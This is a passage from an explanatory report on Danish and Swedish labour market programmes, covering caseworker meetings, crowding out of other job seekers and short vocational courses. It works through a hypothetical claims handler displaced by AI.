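Early activation had a drawback for people who did not find work before it began. Women in the treatment group were temporarily less likely to be in work, which Maibom and colleagues interpret as a lock-in effect. If AI reduced hiring in many office occupations at once, more people would still be unemployed when the programme began, so the threat effect would shrink and the lock-in effect would apply to more people.

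### What Swedish caseworkers did with extra meetings

The Danish trials show that meetings can work, but give limited evidence on what caseworkers did to help. Cheung and colleagues recorded what caseworkers did in a larger Swedish trial in 2015, which covered newly unemployed people at 72 employment offices, about a quarter of the country's total. At half of the offices, caseworkers were to call randomly selected job seekers to extra meetings in their first three months. Some offices held three extra individual meetings in person, some held them by phone or online, and others ran group seminars on subjects such as CV writing.

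Job seekers in the treatment group were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to leave unemployment within three months than others at the same offices, an increase of roughly 10 percent. Part of that gap arose because the others did worse, and the gain was 1.8 points compared with people at offices that held no extra meetings. These figures are averages for the whole treatment group, only 23 percent of whom attended an extra meeting.

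The main change was that caseworkers told job seekers about more vacancies. Referrals rose by 6.5 percent, and applications to the referred jobs rose by about a fifth. Caseworkers did not report more people for searching too little or offer more training in how to search, and job seekers did not send more applications overall. In the formula, the meetings raised *s* and left *n* unchanged.

Referrals may not explain the whole effect. Caseworkers made only about one extra referral for every ten people in the treatment group. Even if the true gain was 1.8 points, at least one in six of those referrals would have had to get someone out of unemployment for referrals to explain all of it. That is a high success rate for a job application, so the meetings probably also helped in ways the registers do not record.

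The comparison of meeting formats, however, suggests that referrals matter. In-person and remote meetings both led to more referrals and reduced unemployment over the first year by about seven days per person. Group meetings did not increase referrals, presumably because caseworkers had no time to discuss suitable vacancies with each of the 10 to 15 people present, and their effect of about three days could be due to chance. The difference between the formats is too uncertain to confirm that referrals matter, but it is consistent with the Danish ranking.

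A trial in Amsterdam in 2012–13 also supports direct contact with vacancies. Bolhaar, Ketel and van der Klaauw (2019), in *Caseworker's discretion and the effectiveness of welfare-to-work programs*, studied welfare recipients whom caseworkers expected to find work within six months. Matching them to a vacancy, often with a trial period or a wage subsidy, improved their employment and earnings. An eight-week job search course had mainly adverse effects.

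### Back to the same kind of work

Most of these trials measured whether people found a job, but not whether it was a new kind of job. Cheung and colleagues looked more closely at occupations and found that caseworkers increased referrals by about 5 percent both inside and outside the job seeker's preferred occupational group, so the mix hardly changed. Vikström, who helped run the Swedish trial, concludes in *Evaluating active labour market policies using randomised control trials* (2026), a review of Nordic trials, that job seekers applied to the most relevant jobs earlier but did not broaden their search to other occupations or more distant places.

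Pay in the first job after unemployment did not change either, so the meetings neither pushed people into lower-paid work nor helped them reach better-paid jobs. They helped people return sooner to much the same labour market, which is usually what a displaced worker needs after an ordinary layoff.

A Danish trial from 2011 suggests that extra contact may achieve little for people who already have meetings, at least if they are graduates. As Vikström describes, the trial sent some of 3,107 newly unemployed university graduates to private firms and the others to municipal job centres. The firms held more meetings, started earlier and earned three-quarters of their fee only if the graduate found regular work for at least 13 weeks. Rehwald, Rosholm and Svarer found no difference in employment between the groups, and the municipal service cost 21 percent less. The trial does not contradict the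 earlier results, because the municipal group also had meetings.

### People who are further from work

Results are best for people who have just lost their jobs. Kreiner and Svarer report that employment improved less in later Danish trials, which covered long-term recipients of social assistance, people on sickness benefits and young people with mental or cognitive difficulties, and that these programmes often did not give good value for money. In Sweden, Hägglund found that counselling helped when caseworkers offered it to all unemployed young people, but not when they offered it only to those who had been unemployed for a long time.

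Having less education or a long history of unemployment does not by itself seem to be the obstacle. In the 2015 Swedish trial, newly unemployed people with either background gained at least as much as others, although most of the differences could be due to chance. Being ill or currently out of work for a long time may matter more, because a referral helps only if an employer is willing to consider the person.

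Displaced office workers usually start close to the labour market, with recent experience, references and a work routine. They could lose these advantages if they spent a year applying for jobs in an occupation that was no longer hiring, and meetings might then help them less. This is a reason for caseworkers to discuss other occupations early.

### A claims handler whose occupation has stopped hiring

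Suppose the Copenhagen claims handler normally sends ten applications a month, each with a 3 percent chance of leading to a job. Then insurers stop hiring claims handlers, and the chance falls to 0.3 percent. Payroll departments are still hiring, and an application there has a 2 percent chance because she has less relevant experience. With these invented numbers, the formula gives her chance of finding work within a month:

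| What she does | Insurers hiring normally | Insurers not hiring |
|---|---|---|
| 10 applications for claims jobs | 26% | 3% |
| 20 applications for claims jobs | 46% | 6% |
| 10 applications for payroll jobs | 18% | 18% |
| 20 applications for payroll jobs | 33% | 33% |

In normal times, pressing a jobseeker who applies to insurers to send more applications raises her chance of finding work by 20 percentage points. Once insurers stop hiring, the same pressure raises it by only 3 points, and telling her about payroll jobs helps far more. After she starts looking for payroll jobs, pressure becomes useful again because the additional applications go to employers who might hire her. Directing her to payroll would be a mistake if insurers were still hiring, since her chances are lower there. Her caseworker therefore needs to know whether the drop in insurance vacancies is temporary.

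The system is most likely to help her through an individual meeting with someone who knows which related occupations are hiring and can refer her to particular jobs. Caseworkers already do some of this. In the Swedish trial, about 46 percent of referrals were to jobs outside the person's preferred occupational group. But Cheung and colleagues did not report separately how many of those referrals led to work, so the trial does not show whether caseworkers can help someone leave a shrinking occupation.

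The closest Nordic precedent may be a 1975 trial with 500 long-term unemployed people in the Swedish town of Eskilstuna, which Vikström describes. Staff encouraged them to search more broadly and tried to persuade employers to change their requirements and consider these candidates, sometimes with a subsidy. Employment rose overall. A similar approach might persuade a payroll manager that handling claims is relevant experience, which would improve the claims handler's chances without a long course. Still, a result from 1975 is weak evidence about office work today.

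She would also get only two meetings in her first three months, compared with one every two weeks in the successful 2008 trial. Her timetable is closer to the control group's, so she would probably gain less than the seven extra weeks in work measured in the trial.

Some neighbouring jobs will require skills she does not have, and for those a meeting can help only by leading to suitable training. Even when she has the skills, a referral helps her less if many other people get the same one. If caseworkers send every dismissed claims handler in Copenhagen to the same payroll departments, the 2 percent chance in the example will fall.

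## When many job seekers compete for the same vacancies

Studies in Denmark and Sweden suggest that much of the benefit of job search help comes at the expense of other job seekers. Suppose a payroll department in Copenhagen has one vacancy that either of two dismissed claims handlers could fill. A caseworker tells one of them about it, and she applies first and gets the job. An evaluator who compared the two would conclude that the referral worked, even though the department would have hired one of them without it.

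### How extra searching affects hiring

Economists model hiring with a matching function, which relates the number of hires to the number of job seekers, how hard they search and how many vacancies there are. A simple version is:

hires per month = 0.4 × *e*ˣ × √(*U* × *V*)

*U* is the number of job seekers, *V* is the number of vacancies and *e* is average search effort, which is normally 1. The exponent *x* measures how much extra searching adds to total hiring. If *x* is 0, searching harder changes who is hired but not how many people are hired. The 0.4 is an invented scale factor.

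With 1,000 job seekers, 250 vacancies and normal effort, 200 people find work in a month. A programme then makes its participants search 50 percent harder, and *x* is 0.2. Each person's chance of finding work is proportional to their effort, so participants are 1.5 times as likely to find work as others.

| Situation | Participants who find work | Others who find work | Total hires |
|---|---|---|---|
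| No programme | – | 20.0% | 200 |
| Half take part, 250 vacancies | 25.1% | 16.7% | 209 |
| Everyone takes part, 250 vacancies | 21.7% | – | 217 |
| Everyone takes part, 300 vacancies | 23.8% | – | 238 |

A trial that enrolled half of the job seekers would show a gap of more than 8 percentage points between participants' and non-participants' chances of finding work, partly because non-participants did worse than before. Enrolling everyone would raise the chance of finding work by less than 2 points, because participants would no longer have an advantage.

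The last row allows for a response from employers. When vacancies fill faster, recruiting costs less, so firms may advertise more jobs. In the example, 50 extra vacancies more than double the gain from enrolling everyone, but the larger gain is still less than half the gap in the trial.

### What Quickly Back to Work did to the control group

The first evaluations of Quickly Back to Work compared treated and untreated job seekers in the same two counties, so they could not detect crowding out. Graversen and van Ours expected little crowding out because participants never made up more than 8 percent of all unemployed people. Gautier, Muller and colleagues (2018) estimate in *Estimating Equilibrium Effects of Job Search Assistance* that the share reached about 30 percent within the trial counties.

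The evaluation compared the control group with unemployed people in other counties, excluding Copenhagen, and used data from a year earlier to adjust for lasting differences between counties. The programme raised participants' chance of leaving unemployment within three months by 5.9 percentage points and lowered the control group's chance by 3.3 points. More than a third of the 9-point gap between the two groups therefore came from harm to people who did not take part. The harm seems to have been mainly a delay, since after a year the control group was slightly more likely to have left unemployment than the comparison predicted.

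The 3.3-point estimate is not very secure. When Gautier and colleagues use narrower groups of comparison counties, it shrinks to between 1.5 and 2.9 points and is no longer statistically significant. The two trial counties had also volunteered, and anything else that slowed hiring there that winter would look like crowding out.

To estimate the effect of a national programme, the economists built a model in which job seekers decide how many applications to send and firms decide how many vacancies to open. Extra applications can slow hiring in this model, because someone who applies to more places may get two offers, and the employer they turn down has to start again.

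In the model's version of the trial, 24.3 percent of participants find work in a given month, compared with 19.3 percent of the control group. Extending the programme to everyone lowers the monthly chance of finding work by 0.3 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. National unemployment rises by 0.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.2.

In a comparison of only the two groups in the trial, the state saves DKK 14,158 per participant after paying for the programme. But Gautier and colleagues estimate that if everyone were enrolled, spending on benefits and the programme would rise by about 4 percent, though that estimate is also imprecise.

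Whether unemployment would rise or fall depends on the model's assumptions. If participants made up 20 percent of the unemployed in the trial counties, the same harm to the control group would imply stronger crowding out, and a national programme would raise unemployment by almost 1 percentage point. If they made up 50 percent, unemployment would fall. It also falls slightly in two versions of the model with different assumptions about hiring and wages. One of these uses a formula much like the one above and puts *x* at zero, but it fits the data less well.

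The more reliable finding is that the national effect would be much smaller than the trial suggested. In the main version of the model and both alternatives, it is at most about a quarter of the monthly gap between participants and the control group. But the model treats all workers and jobs as identical, so it leaves out any benefit from guiding people to jobs that suit them better.

### Trials designed to detect crowding out

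A two-stage trial measures crowding out more directly. The organisers randomly choose which areas get the programme, and then which job seekers within those areas take part. Researchers can then compare non-participants in programme areas with job seekers in the other areas to measure how much the programme harmed the non-participants.

The 2015 Swedish trial of extra caseworker meetings used this design. Cheung and colleagues found that participants' chance of leaving unemployment within three months rose by 1.8 percentage points, while it fell by 1.5 points for others at the same offices. Out of every 1,000 newly unemployed people at those offices, about 530 were in the treatment group and 470 were not. Roughly ten more people in the treatment group left unemployment than would have otherwise, and about seven fewer in the other group did, so the average gain across both groups was only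 0.25 points.

Even that gain may not have lasted. Over the first year, participants spent about two fewer days unemployed and the others about four more. That averages to about one extra day per person, which is small enough to be due to chance.

Cheung and colleagues conclude that non-participants lost out because of competition for jobs, not because caseworkers neglected them. Non-participants got as many meetings and referrals as before, and their caseworkers were no busier or less experienced. More staff would solve the problem if neglect were the cause.

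*Insatser som leder till jobb?* (Böhlmark 2026), a review for the Swedish public employment service, reports that ignoring crowding out overstates the average effect of the meetings by 89 percent. That figure appears to refer to participants, whose lead over others at the same offices was nearly twice their true gain. The error is larger for the labour market as a whole. Assuming that non-participants lost nothing would imply an average gain of about 1.9 points, around seven times the actual gain.

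An earlier two-stage trial of counselling in France, by Crépon and colleagues, covered highly educated people under 30 who had been unemployed for at least six months. Cheung and colleagues describe the losses to non-participants as larger than the gains to participants, so that counselling reduced employment overall. Gautier and colleagues describe the losses to non-participants as small and statistically insignificant, perhaps because few job seekers took part. Both descriptions could be right, since a small loss per person adds up when non-participants greatly outnumber participants, but the total loss would then be uncertain.

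The Swedish model predicts that a national programme would reduce unemployment by 0.2 percentage points, a somewhat better result than the Danish model's. One likely reason is that Swedish participants applied to better-chosen jobs without sending more applications, so they caused less congestion in hiring.

### When crowding out is strongest

If vacancies are plentiful, an extra application may fill a post that would otherwise have stayed empty for weeks. But it mostly changes who gets the job if each vacancy already attracts several suitable people, and *x* in the formula would then be closer to zero.

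The Swedish trial supports this. The table divides the offices by whether local unemployment was above or below the median for Swedish municipalities. The last column is a rough calculation that assumes the same share of participants in both groups.

| Local unemployment | Participants | Others at the same offices | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the median | +2.6 points | −0.1 points | +1.3 points |
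| Above the median | +1.3 points | −3.0 points | −0.7 points |

An ordinary trial would have suggested the opposite, that the meetings worked better in weak labour markets, because the gap between participants and others was 4.3 points where unemployment was high and 2.7 points where it was low. The difference between those gaps could be due to chance, but it illustrates how such a trial can mislead. Böhlmark cites small Swedish trials by Hägglund in which intensive help worked particularly well in weak labour markets. Those trials measured only the effect on participants, some of whom may have taken jobs that other job seekers would have got.

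Low national unemployment does not rule out crowding out. Quickly Back to Work ran during a boom, yet it still seems to have substantially reduced the control group's chances of finding work.

Crowding out may also diminish as employers adjust. A few months after the Danish trial stopped enrolling people, the trial counties had 13 to 18 percent more vacancies than expected, though the increase had disappeared by the autumn. In Sweden, vacancies did not respond in the spring but were about 7 percent higher in the autumn, an estimate of borderline statistical significance. Kreiner and Svarer credit compulsory activation with much of the long fall in Danish unemployment. Activation could not have had that effect if extra searching only changed who got the jobs. Their before-and-after evidence is inconclusive, but it is a reason not to treat the short-run losses as permanent.

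Böhlmark concludes that the employment service should use intensive job search help more in booms than in downturns, even though people need help most in downturns. The argument is weaker for the long-term unemployed. Helping them get jobs ahead of others may be worth some crowding out if the people they displace can easily find other work. In the Swedish trial, the losses from crowding out seemed to be spread fairly evenly between people with short and long histories of unemployment, although these estimates are imprecise.

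### Why retraining may cause less crowding out

Job search assistance mostly helps people more quickly find vacancies they could already fill. Retraining can move them to an occupation where employers can't find enough applicants, which leaves fewer competitors for those who stay in their old occupation.

Suppose 400 claims handlers are competing for 25 vacancies, while 100 people are looking for work in another occupation with 225 vacancies. With normal search effort, the formula gives 40 hires in the first occupation and 60 in the second. If 100 of the claims handlers had retrained for the second occupation, there would be about 35 hires in the first and 85 in the second, which is a fifth more hiring in total without any new vacancies.

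Retraining would still crowd some people out. In this example, the monthly chance of finding a job would fall from 60 to 42 percent for people who were already looking for work in the second occupation. If the claims handlers retrained for an occupation as crowded as their own, total hiring would not rise.

There is much less evidence on retraining than on meetings. Böhlmark reports that researchers think training causes little crowding out, particularly when it prepares people for occupations with a shortage of workers. This is an expert judgement that nobody appears to have tested with a two-stage trial, and there is some evidence against it. Gautier and colleagues report that Ferracci, Jolivet and van den Berg found strong evidence that a French training programme affected other job seekers too. That study compared areas where different shares of the unemployed took part. Areas that train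 more people may differ in other ways, so the study is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

A randomised trial on the Swedish employment service's job site tested more directly whether encouraging people to search more widely avoids crowding out other job seekers. An AI tool recommended vacancies based on what each user had clicked on. Böhlmark reports that the tool raised employment by 0.6 percent within six months and caused little crowding out. There were signs that it worked better when it suggested jobs in other occupations.

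A similar Danish trial by Altmann and colleagues had less encouraging results. Recommendations led people to search more widely, but in regions where many job seekers got them, the overall effects on employment and earnings were small or negative. Advice to look elsewhere can itself cause crowding if too many people get the same suggestions.

### Office occupations with few vacancies

None of these studies measured crowding out within a single occupation or after a shock caused by AI, so applying their results to office work requires some inference. But Sweden already has the conditions that make crowding out worse. White-collar vacancies there have fallen by about half since late 2022, and more white-collar workers are unemployed. If much of the fall in vacancies is due to the weak economy, the problem should ease when hiring recovers.

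If AI causes the job losses, employers are also less likely to respond by creating jobs. In the models, firms open more vacancies when vacancies become easier to fill. An insurer that no longer needs people to check claims gains nothing from being able to hire them faster. Lower wages might persuade some employers to keep people on, but probably not where software does the work for much less.

A mass programme for displaced office workers could also harm people outside it. Experienced claims handlers who get help applying for junior administrative jobs would compete with young graduates, whom firms are already hiring less. An evaluation that followed only the claims handlers would miss the harm to the graduates. Help from a Swedish transition council could also put other job seekers at a disadvantage, since people who start searching during their notice period reach vacancies before those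 who are already unemployed.

Caseworker meetings may still be worthwhile for displaced office workers. In the Swedish trial, meetings did almost no harm to other job seekers where unemployment was low, and the same may be true in occupations that are still hiring. But a caseworker helping 200 dismissed claims handlers would probably achieve more by directing them to several such occupations than by sending them all to payroll.

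## Short vocational courses

If a dismissed claims handler in Denmark lacks the skills for occupations that are still hiring, her caseworker can send her on a course that lasts a few weeks. For years, economists who evaluated these courses mostly concluded that they did little good. Newer studies from Denmark and Sweden are much more positive. However, the main Danish estimate is imprecise, and many of the courses taught office tasks that AI can now do.

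### What the courses teach

Danish researchers call these courses classroom training. Humlum and colleagues studied people who became unemployed between 2012 and 2017 and met a caseworker at least once. Caseworkers sent 39 percent of them on a course within a year. On average, the first course started in week 18 and a participant's courses lasted 52 days in total, or a little over seven weeks.

Until recently, researchers knew little about what the courses contained, because official records listed about two-thirds of them under "other activation". Peter Hummelgaard, a former employment minister, complained that this category cost about DKK 4.5 billion a year and that no evidence supported most of it.

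Humlum and colleagues used more than 9,000 course titles to identify what the courses offered. About 48 percent taught skills, 41 percent offered coaching, counselling and similar support, and 11 percent taught people how to search for a job. Their main result therefore covers much more than vocational courses.

The typical vocational course lasted about a month and prepared people for particular tasks. Eight of the ten most popular courses taught office software or bookkeeping. The most popular taught simple spreadsheet calculations, and others covered formatting short texts, processing vouchers and placing accounts in a balance sheet. The remaining two of the ten were a forklift certificate and an assessment of basic skills.

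### How birthdays help to measure the effect

Many Danish job centres assign job seekers to caseworkers by the day of the month they were born. One caseworker might see people born from the 1st to the 7th, and a colleague those born from the 8th to the 15th. As in Quickly Back to Work, birthdays split job seekers into comparable groups, but here the groups differ in their chance of getting a course because some caseworkers are keener on courses than others.

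Suppose two caseworkers at the same job centre each see 1,000 job seekers. One sends 350 of them on a course and the other sends 430, a difference of 8 percentage points. That is about the real difference between the least and most course-minded caseworkers at a Danish job centre. Two years later, the second caseworker's job seekers work 2.3 hours a month more on average. If the 80 extra courses caused the whole difference, the effect of each course is:

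effect = difference in average hours ÷ difference in share sent on a course = 2.3 ÷ 0.08 ≈ 29 hours a month

The averages are invented, but they give the same result as the study. The estimate applies only to job seekers who would have got a course from one caseworker but not the other. Those who would have got a course from either caseworker, or from neither, do not affect it.

The method works only if birthdays split job seekers at random. Humlum and colleagues checked this by testing whether people's age, education and work history predicted how keen their caseworker was on courses. These traits did not predict the keenness of the caseworker implied by the birthday rule, but they did predict that of the caseworker people actually saw, because job centres broke the rule in nearly half of all cases and did not do so at random. The researchers therefore used the caseworker implied by the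 rule in their analysis.

The method also assumes that keen caseworkers do not help people in other ways. Even a small violation would cause a large error because the calculation divides by 0.08. If keen caseworkers also gave slightly better advice, worth half an hour of work a month per job seeker, the estimated effect of a course would be about 6 hours a month too high.

Several checks support the result. Keen caseworkers had no more experience than others and did not see people sooner, and adjusting for the number and timing of meetings hardly changed the result. Among people who left unemployment before meeting any caseworker, those whose birthday would have assigned them to a keen one did no better than others. But these checks cannot rule out that keen caseworkers were simply better at motivating people.

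Finally, the estimate assumes that a caseworker who is keen on courses sends everyone a less keen colleague would have sent, as well as some others. If the two favoured different people, the extra courses would not explain the difference in hours. Caseworkers who were keener on courses for one group of job seekers were also keener on them for other groups, which supports this assumption. They were no more or less likely than their colleagues to send people on work placements, so the estimate does not mix the effects of the two kinds of programme.

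The main sample covers about 167,000 unemployment spells at 51 of Denmark's 94 job centres. It leaves out non-Western immigrants because, as in the 2008 trials, their recorded birthdays are not always correct.

### Large gains after two years

The table gives the estimated effects towards the end of the second year after people lost their jobs.

| Outcome | Effect of being sent on a course | 95% confidence interval |
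|---|---|---|
| Hours worked per month | +29 | 8 to 50 |
| Share of people in work | +21 points | 7 to 35 points |
| Monthly earnings | +DKK 5,900 | DKK 1,800 to 10,000 |

The courses raised both hours and earnings by almost 30 percent of their levels before job loss. Most of the gain came from people who would otherwise not have been working. Hourly pay rose briefly, then returned to what it would have been without the courses.

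The gain was 20 hours a month towards the end of the third year and 17 after that, though the 17-hour gain could be due to chance. The sample was smaller by then, so it is unclear whether the effect was fading.

The researchers roughly estimate that a course costs about DKK 23,000 and raises earnings by about DKK 62,000 over the four quarters with the clearest gains. That is a very good return, but the estimate leaves out any harm to other job seekers and many people's dislike of compulsory courses.

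Work placements and wage subsidies, the main alternatives to courses, had no measurable effect after two years. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large benefit or a large harm, so the study does not show whether courses work better than placements.

### Why earlier studies reached the opposite conclusion

In a 2016 review that Humlum and colleagues cite, McCall, Smith and Wunsch concluded that Danish classroom training was "largely ineffective in raising their participants' employment rates". They judged programmes that resembled ordinary jobs to be much better. Munch, one of Humlum's co-authors, co-wrote two of the earlier Danish studies with discouraging results.

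Most of that research compared participants with people of similar age, education and work history who did not take a course. Humlum and colleagues got a similar result when they used this method on their own data. After two years, participants worked about 17 hours a month less than comparable non-participants, which would mean that the courses did serious harm.

The explanation is selection bias. Suppose two former bookkeepers have identical records, but one expects a job offer next week. She has no reason to start a course, and her caseworker has little reason to insist. The other has no prospects and takes the course. A year later the first is more likely to be in work, and an economist who doesn't know about the expected offer will wrongly attribute the difference to the course.

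Humlum and colleagues used the same registers to adjust for 75 characteristics and to match each participant with a similar non-participant, but the estimates stayed negative. They also excluded people who had found work before the course period began, but this removed only 8 percent of the gap between the ordinary estimate and the birthday-based one.

The birthday method avoids this problem. Its results differ from the older estimates, which makes a negative result from an ordinary comparison weak evidence that a course failed. The difference does not prove that every older estimate was wrong, because the courses and the people who took them have also changed.

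### Threat, lock-in and post-programme effects

To separate threat, lock-in and post-programme effects, Humlum and colleagues grouped people by whether they were still waiting for a course, were attending one, had left early or had completed it. After a year, about two-thirds of those sent on a course had completed it.

In the first months, the prospect of having to take a course led some people to find work sooner (a threat effect), but people were slower to find work while taking a course (a lock-in effect). The gains in the second year came mainly from people who had completed their courses (a post-programme effect).

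Splitting the effects this way requires an assumption about how people at each stage would have fared without a course. The simplest assumption is that they would all have fared the same, which is doubtful because people who completed a course had not found work before it ended. Allowing for such differences gave similar results. It also suggested that people who completed a course would otherwise have had unusually poor prospects, which helps explain why they gained so much.

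In Quickly Back to Work, by contrast, most of the effect came before the full-time programme began. For people whose old occupation has stopped hiring, an effect that comes after a programme is more promising than a threat effect, because a skill can help even someone who is already searching as hard as possible.

In the 2023 version of the study, Humlum and colleagues found signs that participants' job applications succeeded more often, but did not find that participants searched harder.

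### New occupations and old ones

The best evidence that the courses taught something useful comes from the jobs people found afterwards. Humlum and colleagues grouped skills courses with coaching and counselling, because course titles did not always distinguish them clearly, and compared this group with job-search courses. The first group raised working hours by 22 hours a month and the job-search courses by 30, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two groups differed more in their effects on people's occupations.

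| Effect on the share of people in work after two years | In their old occupation | In a different occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Skills courses and coaching | −4 points | +21 points |
| Job-search courses | +1 point | +13 points |

Only the 21-point increase is statistically significant. All the gain from skills courses and coaching came from people who changed occupation.

Job-search courses mainly raised employment in people's old occupations, by 11 percentage points in the first three months, and the effect then faded. The average course did not begin until week 18, so most people could not yet have learned anything from it. The early gain looks more like chance or a threat effect, where people find work sooner to avoid the course, than evidence that CV lessons work.

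The move to new occupations also makes it less likely that caseworkers who were keen on courses were simply good at their job in general. Better advice alone would probably have helped people return to their old occupations too. In the Swedish trial of extra meetings, caseworkers helped people find work sooner but did not get them to search more broadly.

Even so, the study does not show that vocational courses alone changed people's occupations. Coaching made up much of the combined group, and some of it covered how to move to another industry. A bookkeeper might change occupation because she learned to drive a forklift, or because a coach persuaded her that a logistics firm would value her experience. A government deciding what to fund would need to know whether the course or the coaching led to the change.

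### Workers in jobs that could move abroad

If courses help people leave their old occupations, they should help most when those occupations have poor prospects. To test this, Humlum and colleagues ranked occupations by how easily employers could move the work abroad. Jobs score high if they involve little personal contact and do not have to be done in a particular place. The researchers split job seekers into the quarter with the highest scores and everyone else.

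After two years, courses had added 54.9 hours of work a month for people from the most offshorable occupations and 18.6 hours for the rest. The employment rate rose by 33 percentage points in the first group and 16 in the second. People from offshorable occupations had especially poor prospects without a course, so they had more to gain from one.

This result is the most encouraging one for displaced office workers, but also one of the least certain. The difference between the groups has a *p*-value of 0.14, which means that if courses helped both groups equally, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in seven. Böhlmark, citing the 2023 version of the study, describes the difference as statistically significant, but in the 2025 version it is not.

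The high-scoring group also mixes quite different kinds of work. It includes 3,985 general office clerks and 3,691 clerical and customer support workers, whose work AI can increasingly do, but the largest occupation is cleaning, with 5,517 people. Cleaners cannot do their work from abroad, yet they score highly because it involves little personal contact. The researchers do not report a separate estimate for clerks, so cleaners or shelf fillers may have gained more than clerks did.

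Humlum and colleagues estimate that sending everyone in the high-scoring group on courses would raise the average gain per participant from 24 to 52 hours a month. That estimate depends on the same uncertain difference. It is a reasonable basis for testing courses for displaced clerks, but a government should not count on gains of that size.

### How much of the estimated gain to believe

A 21-point increase in employment is remarkably large for courses that last about seven weeks. If it applied to all of the 39 percent of job seekers who were sent on a course, the courses would raise employment by about 8 points among everyone who met a caseworker. That is possible, but few labour market programmes have effects close to that size.

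The true effect could be considerably smaller than the estimate. The confidence interval extends down to 7 points, and caseworkers who favour courses might also be kinder or more skilled in ways the study did not measure, which could explain part of the estimate. Revisions to the study also changed the estimated gain in hours, from 25 percent in the 2023 version to 29 percent in the 2025 version.

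People who volunteer for courses may gain less from them than people who are reluctant to attend. The researchers estimate that the gain ranged from 17 hours a month for those most willing to take a course to 45 hours for those least willing. This pattern is uncertain too, but it suggests that a purely voluntary scheme might miss many of the people whom courses would help most, which would be a reason to encourage reluctant people to attend.

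The timing of the study probably improved the results. Danish employment was growing for most of the period, and the researchers measured outcomes only up to 2019, before the pandemic. People who finished a bookkeeping or forklift course were usually looking for work when employers wanted more staff. The same course could help much less if employers in the new occupation were cutting jobs.

The study compared job seekers at the same job centres, so it could not detect whether participants took jobs that others would have got. The gain for Denmark as a whole may therefore be smaller.

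### What Swedish studies found

Swedish labour market training resembles the vocational part of the Danish programme, but the employment service chooses courses and participants more selectively. The courses prepare people for occupations that are short of workers. Participants must normally be at least 25, and a caseworker must judge that they are motivated, able to complete the course and likely to benefit. Most courses begin with a trial period in which people can find out whether the work suits them.

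According to Böhlmark's review, recent studies by the Swedish employment service find that the training raises employment by about 10 percentage points two to five years after people start. There are also gains after one year, and they are largest for people with little education, people born abroad and people who had already been unemployed for more than a year.

The most influential Swedish study, by van den Berg and Vikström, followed participants for up to ten years. It found lasting gains in earnings, even for groups that had gained little in the first year or so. Over ten years, participants earned on average about SEK 90,000 more than they would have without the training. They were also more likely to be in work and less likely to need social assistance.

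At the estimated Danish gain of DKK 5,900 a month, a participant would earn about as much extra as the Swedish total in little more than a year. Different courses, periods and participants could explain part of the gap, and the Swedish total accounts for income that people lost while training. But the Swedish result is another reason to place the Danish estimate in the upper part of the plausible range. An effect of about 10 points fits the recent Swedish studies and lies within the Danish margin of error, so it is a more cautious basis for planning than 21 points.

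Most of the Swedish studies compare participants with people who look similar in the registers, the method that gave misleading results in Denmark. If people with poor prospects are more likely to train in Sweden, as they are in Denmark, the true gains are larger than the estimates. But Swedish caseworkers select people they expect to succeed, and the estimates would be too high if the comparison group includes people the caseworkers would have turned down, which nobody knows.

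Böhlmark thinks that detailed employment histories probably remove most of the bias, but would still like a large randomised trial. Until someone runs one, the best evidence is that researchers using different methods have found lasting benefits in two countries.

### When Swedish training failed

Richardson and van den Berg judged that the costs of Swedish training exceeded its benefits between 1993 and 2000, a period that began in a deep recession. De Luna and colleagues found the opposite for 2002–04.

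Results improved again from 2016, when training began to raise employment by 5 to 10 percentage points. The employment service had started to match courses more closely to employers' needs and to admit only people likely to benefit. The service credits these changes with the improvement, although other changes in the labour market could also have contributed.

The value of a course also depends on its subject. In 2025 the employment service compared the benefits and costs of training in different fields five years after the course.

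| Field | Approximate net gain per participant after five years |
|---|---|
| Transport, IT and technology, machine work | SEK 20,000 to 40,000 |
| Health and social care, cleaning, office work and finance | SEK 10,000 to 20,000 |
| Crafts, retail, construction | Around zero |
| Restaurants, farming and forestry, culture | Costs exceeded benefits |

Courses in office work and IT were therefore worth their cost. But a five-year follow-up published in 2025 can cover only people who trained around 2020 or earlier, before employers had generative AI. Generative AI may reduce the demand that made those courses worthwhile.

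How well training works in a downturn is less clear. The lock-in effect is smaller, because people on a course miss fewer job opportunities when there are few jobs. Swedish research that Böhlmark cites found that the benefits could take longer to appear in a downturn, while a German study found that they were larger. Böhlmark sees no firm reason to restrict training to either booms or downturns.

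These findings apply to occupations in which hiring recovers when the economy does. If employers have automated the work, it will not help workers to wait for hiring to resume.

### What a course would have to do for a displaced clerk

The Copenhagen claims handler would give up less by taking a course after insurers stopped hiring. With the numbers from the earlier example, if the course kept her from applying for two months, she would miss a 46 percent chance of a claims job while insurers were hiring, but only a 6 percent chance after they stopped.

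Whether she gains anything depends on the employers she trains for. Suppose a payroll course doubles the chance that each application to a payroll department succeeds. While those departments are hiring, the chance rises from 2 to 4 percent. If they are automating too, it rises from 0.2 to 0.4 percent. With these invented numbers, and ten applications in every month that she searches, her chances are:

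| Chance of a payroll job within six months | Payroll departments hiring | Payroll departments automating |
|---|---|---|
| Applies at once, without a course | 70% | 11% |
| Takes a two-month course, then applies | 80% | 15% |

A payroll course helps a jobseeker whether or not payroll departments are automating, but if they are, she will probably still be unemployed after taking it. Her caseworker should therefore check vacancies in the new occupation and its exposure to AI before booking the course. A current shortage of workers doesn't justify the course if the shortage is likely to end before she has worked long enough to make up for the time she spent training.

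The content of the courses is an even greater concern. Many of the Danish courses that Humlum and colleagues evaluated taught spreadsheets, text formatting and basic bookkeeping. Between 2012 and 2017, these skills could help a former cleaner or shop assistant get an office job, but AI can now often do this kind of routine cognitive work. A claims handler already has most of these skills, so she would have gained less from such a course even in those years.

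Useful courses for her would have to build on what she knows. She might learn the tax and holiday rules needed to spot mistakes in automated payroll calculations, or the regulations on insurance complaints. Such courses fit the checking and compliance work that Danish chatbot users say AI has created. But nobody appears to have measured whether they help displaced clerks find jobs, and employers may prefer to train their own staff for that work.

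The Danish rules do not guarantee her a suitable course, since guidance alone can now count as her compulsory programme. Participants in the Danish study had been unemployed for an average of four months when they were sent to a course. An earlier start would be better for her if her old occupation has clearly stopped hiring. Otherwise, starting early could keep her from finding a claims job on her own.

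A few weeks of teaching can close only a small gap in skills. Someone who processed claims might be able to learn payroll work in that time, but retraining for nursing or electrical work would take a year or more.

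## Long retraining and paid study leave

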